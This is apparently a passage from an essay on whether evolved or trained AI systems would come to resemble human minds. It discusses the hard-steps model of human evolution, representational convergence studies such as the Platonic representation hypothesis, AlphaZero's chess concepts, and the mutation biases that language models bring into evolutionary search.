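Mills and colleagues find parts of human intelligence across the animal kingdom. Wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes can follow another animal's gaze, and many species solve puzzle boxes. Mills and colleagues quote the neuroscientists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, who found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. On this view, humans differ from other animals mostly in how far they have developed abilities that already existed.

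But a precursor can be very different from the ability it precedes. Animal signals mostly concern the here and now. No other living species communicates as humans do, with arbitrary symbols that can refer to absent or imaginary things and a grammar that can nest phrases within phrases.

Cumulative culture has a similar record. Many animals learn from each other, but humans keep improving what they learn, and after enough generations the result is something nobody could have invented alone. Some animals do this to a limited extent. When researchers repeatedly replaced one bird in a pair of homing pigeons with an inexperienced one, the pairs' routes home got more efficient over successive replacements. Bumblebees have learned from trained bees to open a two-step puzzle box that they didn't solve on their own. Neither species has anything like human technology, which people have built up over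 thousands of years.

Tool use, learning and problem-solving appeared in lineages as far apart as crows and octopuses. The abilities that led to science and computers appeared only in one human species, or perhaps a few very closely related ones. Designers therefore have better precedents for evolving an agent as capable as a crow than for evolving one that can do science.

### The hard steps

Human-level intelligence may have appeared only once because it was extremely unlikely. The physicist Brandon Carter argued for this in 1983 by comparing the age of the Earth when humans appeared, about 4.5 billion years, with the time the Sun will shine steadily, about 10 billion years. He saw no reason why a star's lifetime should be related to how long evolution takes to produce observers. If evolution usually took much less time than the Sun will last, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger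 Earth. If it usually took far longer, most planets would never produce observers, and those that did would tend to do so fairly late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that human evolution had passed through one or two "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available.

The model can estimate how many such steps there were. Suppose a step is so improbable that a planet would usually wait longer than its habitable lifetime, $t_h$. On the few planets where the step does happen in time, it is about as likely to happen at one moment as at another, so on average it comes halfway through. With $n$ steps that have to happen in order, the average time of step $m$ is

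$$\langle t_m\rangle=\frac{m\,t_h}{n+1}.$$

With Carter's figure of 10 billion years, one step gives an average arrival time of 5 billion years, close to the actual 4.5 billion. Later work suggests that the Earth will be habitable for only 5 or 6 billion years in total. If humans arrived four-fifths of the way through, the best fit is four steps, because $4/(4+1)=0.8$. The spread around these averages is wide, so we can't determine the number of steps precisely from a single planet.

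Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are innovations that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells or of humans. But an innovation can also look unique because it arose several times and all but one of the lineages died out. For example, algae and plants got their main light-harvesting structures when an ancient cell took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have known about them.

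The first lineage to develop an innovation can also prevent others from repeating it, for example by taking all the available resources. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have done this to other human species, such as the Neanderthals, though researchers disagree about whether we caused their extinction.

Mills and colleagues attribute humans' late arrival to changes in the Earth. People can live permanently only where the air has at least 53 to 59% of today's sea-level oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere didn't reliably reach such levels until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. On this account, humans appeared soon after the planet became suitable for them. Mills and colleagues say their alternative to Carter's model is testable, but don't claim to have disproved his model or shown that humans were inevitable.

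Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but accepts that the Earth needed time to change. He adds periods after some steps during which the next one can't happen. If these delays add up to $\Delta$, the average time of the last step becomes

$$\langle t_n\rangle=\frac{n\,t_h+\Delta}{n+1}.$$

With a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years and delays of 1.5 billion, the average is 4.3 billion years for two steps and about 4.65 billion for three. The actual figure lies between them. Watson's preferred steps are the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the origin of complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates humans from their closest animal relatives.

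The last of these is the most important for evolved minds, and Watson has the better argument on it. He sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. Even if we count only the 400 million years with enough oxygen, animals had a very long time to produce one. Pulling up the ladder can explain why no other species followed us, but not why none came before us. Mills and colleagues point out that an industrial civilisation from the distant past might have left no recognisable traces, but that is no reason to think there was one.

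Astronomers may eventually test part of the dispute. Watson predicts that they will almost certainly find no planets with an oxygen-rich atmosphere like ours. If there are no hard steps, most planets that have life and stay habitable long enough should develop one. But finding oxygen would be evidence about photosynthesis rather than intelligence, since a planet could have plenty of oxygen without intelligent animals.

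### Language as a bottleneck

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, answer Mills and colleagues by proposing a different pair of hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. Both, they argue, had to solve the same kind of problem. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and in these cases the interpreter also depends on the code. Genes, for instance, contain the instructions for building the molecules that read genes. If $C$ is the code and $I$ its interpreter, a stable pair has to satisfy

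$$I^*=f(C^*),\qquad C^*=g(I^*),$$

where $f$ describes how the code specifies its interpreter and $g$ how the organism that results preserves the code. Evolution has to get both roughly right at the same time.

Language could be hard to evolve because using symbols may help an animal only if others around it can use them too. Suppose the ability reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1%, because it needs a larger brain, but raises it by 50% if the animals around it also have the ability. If a share $p$ of them have it, the average gain is $0.5p$, which exceeds the 1% loss only when $p$ is above 2%. Selection removes the ability if it is rarer than that. A mutation that appears in one animal among thousands will therefore usually disappear, although it has a better chance if relatives who share it live together.

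Prokopenko and colleagues describe a more complicated version of this problem, in which only a narrow range of starting conditions leads a population through the bottleneck. They present it as a conjecture and don't estimate how often evolution should succeed. It gives a reason why language might be rare even among clever social animals. An engineer could avoid the difficulty by giving her agents a working language from the start, though any resemblance to people might then come from the language.

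### One ancestor and one planet

Shared ancestry weakens every comparison between animals, however many species it includes. Crows, apes and octopuses all inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, along with many of the genes that build a nervous system. Even microbes use electrical changes in their membranes to sense the world, and Mills and colleagues describe this ability as the origin of nerve cells. So although crows and octopuses became clever separately, both had already inherited much of the biology behind a nervous system.

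Suppose nerve cells evolve on one in a million planets with life, and intelligent animals then evolve on 90% of those planets. The chance that a planet with life produces intelligence would be only 0.9 in a million, but scientists on a planet where it did would see that intelligence had evolved again and again, and might conclude that it was almost inevitable. We can learn something about the 90% figure from animals on Earth, but almost nothing about the one-in-a-million figure.

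The animals also face similar problems because they share a planet. They live under the same gravity, use the same sunlight, and need to find food and avoid predators. Chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows both eat insects hidden in wood or in the ground, so it isn't surprising that both can work out how to reach them with a stick. Programs that compete for processor time don't face this problem unless a designer builds it into their world.

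Digital replays avoid the shared ancestry with living things, but their runs aren't independent of one another either. All 19 runs of Cosmos started from the same programs and used the same instructions. The 96 Core War runs had different starting programs but the same rules and language model. Such experiments show how repeatable evolution is in a given setup. To learn whether human-like minds are a common result of evolution in general, researchers would have to compare searches that use different encodings, ways of producing variation and worlds, and that each produce something intelligent enough to compare with us. So far, no search that began without a model trained on human data has come close to producing such intelligence.

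## Do artificial systems come to resemble human minds?

No one has evolved a general intelligence, so researchers have only indirect evidence of how closely one would resemble a human mind. Most of it comes from neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, and the rest from small evolved systems. This evidence covers abilities and inner workings much better than motives.

### Comparing the insides of two systems

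When a neural network receives a picture or a sentence, each unit in a layer produces a number. These numbers are the layer's representation of the input. Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar representations in each. They can't compare the numbers directly, because one layer may have 500 units and the other 4,000, and the seventh unit in one has no particular relation to the seventh in the other.

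Suppose two networks receive the same six pictures and, to keep things simple, represent each picture by a single number.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Second network | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

In both networks, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the two vehicles and the two fruits. A measure that looks only at nearest neighbours gives a perfect score of 1. If the dog and the pear changed places in the second network, only the car and the lorry would keep the same neighbour in both, and the score would drop to 2/6, or 0.33. The general formula is

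$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of $k$ inputs that network $A$ places closest to input $i$. Two unrelated networks would score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance, which is 0.2 in the example but only about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Despite the perfect score, the first network places animals closer to vehicles than to fruit, and the second does the reverse. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would detect this difference because it compares how the two networks rank all pairs of inputs by distance. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives most weight to the few main ways in which the representations vary. Two networks can therefore look very similar on one measure and quite different on another.

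### One model of reality?

An evolved mind that faced different problems from ours might still resemble ours internally if the Platonic representation hypothesis is right. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that capable networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are both shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive at much the same structure.

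"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks also represented pictures more similarly to one another. It also tested vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and language models on the captions, then compared each input's ten nearest neighbours in the models' representations. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The paper also reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text learn distances between colours that closely match how people see them.

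Huh and colleagues give three reasons why this might happen. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which is the contravariance principle again. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways for them to differ.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges weaknesses in its case for convergence. The highest alignment score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that counts as strong alignment. Some information exists in only one medium, since no caption can fully describe a solar eclipse and no photograph can express a belief in free speech. Researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make the systems converge for reasons unrelated to reality. Systems built for one narrow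 purpose might not converge, because a shortcut may serve them better than an accurate picture of the world. This could also be true of an evolved agent that only has to leave copies of itself.

### What survived the tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can look alike by accident. Some similarity measures, including CKA, rise with the number of units in a layer even when the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each give 100 chances of a lucky match, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600.

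To find out how much similarity arises by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took as their threshold $\tau$ a score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, and any score below 0.25 becomes zero.

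After this correction, CKA no longer rose steadily with model size. Its correlation with language ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45, while that of the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

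Even that agreement may be only rough. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have few other cars near it, so a vision model and a language model will match it with the same ones. With millions of pictures, the vision model's closest match can be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection to 15 million. The agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. Two vision models, or two language models, stayed much more similar to each other as the collection grew, so its size alone doesn't explain the fall.

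When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. On another set of pictures, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with each other when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as much by RSA, which considers the whole ordering. Longer captions increased agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, then made little difference.

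The trend that made the hypothesis attractive, that better language models are more similar to vision models, has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. Newer models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer showed the predicted increase in similarity, though the trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text.

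Researchers disagree about what, if anything, is converging. Koepke and colleagues argue that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse measure, so the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is only agreement on categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. For instance, two networks can both place a fox closer to a dog than to a cat but differ in how much closer they place it. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what the shared representation would be.

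There is also a philosophical objection that two networks with matching structure may represent different things. If dogs in photographs usually stand on grass, a pattern of activity that occurs with dogs will also occur with grass, and the correlation alone can't establish which of them the network represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a general argument of this kind and suggests that researchers look at how a system uses its representations in a task.

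The evidence therefore supports the view that networks trained on pictures and text sort things into similar broad categories. It is weaker evidence about evolved minds, because people took the pictures and wrote the text. Koepke and colleagues think we should expect agreement on categories anyway, because the internet data overlaps. An evolved mind might form the same categories if the agreement comes from the world it lives in. But if the agreement comes from what people choose to photograph and describe, we would have no reason to expect the same categories in an evolved mind that had never encountered human data.

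### Comparisons with brains

Similarity between two networks doesn't show that either resembles a person. Researchers can test for that resemblance more directly by recording brain activity while people or animals see pictures or hear language, and comparing it with a network's activity for the same inputs. Huh and colleagues cite several studies that found substantial alignment between the two. For example, brains and vision networks both detect edges at particular angles in the early stages of processing.

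*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses brain recordings to test the Platonic hypothesis. If brains share the same ideal representation, then the changes that are supposed to bring networks closer to it, such as greater size or a mixture of pictures and text, should also make them more like brains. Even if a language model did become more like brains, the reason would be unclear, because it learned from text that human brains produced.

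Brain comparisons also have the measurement problems that affect comparisons between networks. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of measure can completely change which model looks most like the brain. They also cite work showing that a model with very many units can predict brain recordings well without being especially brain-like. The edge detectors are better evidence because they are a specific feature that anyone can look for. But they belong to an early stage of vision and imply very little about how a system reasons or what it wants.

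### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment that directly compares an evolved network with a trained one. A visitor to Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, had evolved a network that draws a skull. The researchers trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, then examined the internal structure of both.

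Each network receives the position of one point in the picture and returns its colour. Repeating this for every point produces the whole picture, which therefore shows everything the network can do. Researchers can also display the activity of any single unit as a picture. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers but random connection strengths, and trained it until its picture of a skull was practically identical to the evolved network's.

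The two networks were very different internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's internal patterns were a disorderly patchwork, and the picture became symmetrical only in the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues changed one connection at a time in each network. In the evolved network, changing one connection opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, every change produced meaningless distortions. They call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles one idea in several unconnected places, and "entangled", because features that should be independent affect each other. Similarly, if a program draws one eye and mirrors it, a single edit makes both eyes bigger, but if it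 has separate instructions for each eye, the same change takes two edits. If those instructions also affect the nose, the edits will distort the nose.

The trained network was trained directly to produce the skull image. The evolved network inherited its symmetry from earlier networks, whose pictures were symmetrical long before they looked like a face.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets it right, which could mean that it has a single method for adding, or that it has enough separate methods to cover all the usual cases. Fracture isn't necessarily a sign of an alien mind, because people also use shortcuts that work in one setting and fail in another.

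Kumar and colleagues call their work a position paper and its setting a toy domain. They analyse the skull and two other Picbreeder images in depth. The networks used unusual units, some of which make symmetry very easy to produce, and the evolutionary algorithm started with small networks and gradually added to them. Every selection was also made by people, who tend to like symmetry. When Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human selection, they got more bloated networks. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the open-ended search mattered more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

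The skull experiment shows that two systems can behave identically and work very differently inside. This is consistent with the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi, which guarantee a close match only where the task forces networks to use nearly all their units. The trained network had far more capacity than it needed to draw one skull. The experiment doesn't show that evolution produces orderly or human-like internal structure. It clearly did not in Thompson's evolved circuit, which separated two tones in a way that baffled engineers.

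### What AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is a better test of whether a system can arrive at human ideas on its own. It learned chess by playing itself, without human games to copy, and became stronger than any person. It used gradient descent instead of evolution, but its opponents improved along with it, as in an open-ended search.

Tom McGrath and others had earlier found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for both concepts that people have and concepts that people lack. They treated a concept as a direction in a layer's activity. For the concept of a bishop, for example, they looked for a direction along which positions with a bishop lie further than positions without one. They then tested whether the direction also separates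 positions they hadn't used to find it.

The method worked in 99% of the test cases for the presence of particular pieces, about 92% for strategic themes from a standard set of chess exercises, and about 76% for a group of concepts from the chess program Stockfish. The result for pieces is unsurprising, since the network receives the position of every piece as input. The strategic themes are better evidence of rediscovery, because nobody gave AlphaZero those categories.

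A concept that researchers can detect in a network might still have no effect on the network's decisions. Schut and colleagues therefore strengthened the activity along some of the strategic directions, and AlphaZero got better at exercises on those themes. This suggests that the directions have at least some influence on how it plays.

To find unfamiliar concepts, the researchers compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games. In one layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. The researchers kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and that they could teach to another AI system. They then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, three of whom were rated between 2700 and 2800.

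Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from very few puzzles. If the puzzles were spread evenly over the three stages, the first three players had 12 in each test and the fourth had 16, so the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. Together, the four would have gone from 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The players' comments add some support. In one position, AlphaZero's plan included advancing a pawn that was sheltering its king, which chess players usually avoid.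 A grandmaster who had missed the idea called it "not natural" but could explain its purpose.

AlphaZero shares some of our chess concepts and has others that strong players didn't have but could apparently learn. Minsky would expect the overlap, since AlphaZero and human players face the same problem. But the study could only find concepts that take the form of a direction, and the researchers kept only those that seemed teachable. AlphaZero may contain stranger concepts that this method would miss or discard. AlphaZero's motives aren't evidence for either view, since its designers simply rewarded it for winning.

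### Hide-and-seek

Agents in a simulated world can develop a wider range of skills than a chess program can. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of agents in a world with movable boxes and ramps. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for success at hide-and-seek but not for using tools.

The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to get over obstacles, which put new pressure on the hiders. Baker and colleagues identified six phases of strategy. Competition created new problems for the agents, much as parasites did in Tierra, although these agents learned instead of evolving.

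Baker and colleagues also compared these agents with agents that learned from intrinsic motivation, an internal reward for things like exploring. They report that competition led to skills much more relevant to humans, and tested this by having agents from each group learn new tasks.

The experiment supports the view that tool use is a common solution to common problems, since the agents discovered it without ever seeing a person. But the designers had supplied boxes that could serve as walls and ramps that could serve as ladders. In a world of drifting chemicals, agents might have developed equally clever behaviour that no observer would call human-like. The experiment also doesn't show that the agents felt safer inside the shelters they built.

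### Human habits inside the search

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn from human text, and much of their likeness to us, including their vocabulary, programming style and talk of hopes and fears, comes from that text. An evolutionary search that uses a language model to write its variants, as AlphaEvolve does, inherits these habits.

According to *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025), ordinary mutation is in effect equally likely to produce any design one random change away from the parent, whereas a language model is more likely to make some changes than others. Which changes are more likely depends on the model's training data. *DEI* (2026) gives the example that a model trained mostly on Python tutorials will organise its programs differently from one trained on competition code.

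Such a preference can determine which of several equally good designs takes over, as mutation bias did with Johnston and colleagues' tile shapes. Mutation there favoured simple shapes, whereas a language model is biased towards whatever is common in its training data.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured how narrow these preferences are. They asked language models to repeatedly change a short program that steers an agent around a grid, and accepted every valid change so selection played no part. After 300 changes, they counted the different programs and different structures that had appeared. A program that turns left at a wall and one that turns right are different programs with the same structure.

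The wording of the request had a large effect. The table gives averages over 30 runs with each wording for one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and approximate figures for ordinary random mutation.

| What the model was asked for | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
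| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary random mutation, no language model | 270 | 143 |

Across 50 different wordings, the typical run produced only about ten structures. Many runs ended up alternating between the same few programs. A request for small changes doesn't fully explain this, because 300 small changes can add up to a large one unless they keep cancelling out.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini, when allowed to reason first, produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per wording, so they treat these differences with caution. They also used one small programming language and didn't check what the programs did.

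The study shows that language models often return to a few structures, but it doesn't show that people prefer those structures too. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that the structures may come from the training data, but they don't compare the results with human-written code. A direct test would run the same search with a language model and with random mutation, then measure which set of successful programs more closely resembles what human programmers write for the same task.

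In the Core War experiment, the warriors' code stayed varied while their scores became more alike, and Gurkan and colleagues think selection may sometimes hide a model's tendency to repeat itself. Many systems already counteract this tendency by keeping unusual candidates. *DEI* recommends using several models with different tendencies, which should widen the search. But if all of them were trained on human writing, mixing them won't remove the tendencies they share.

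Human habits can also enter through the judging of candidates. OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, and AlphaEvolve can use one to grade qualities that are hard to compute. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed designs are familiar, and the judge accepts half of the familiar ones but only a tenth of the unfamiliar ones. Then 450 familiar and 10 unfamiliar designs survive, so the familiar share rises from 90% to about 98% in one round. The designer may not have intended to select for familiarity, and if she sees only the survivors, she could easily conclude that evolution had converged on human ideas.
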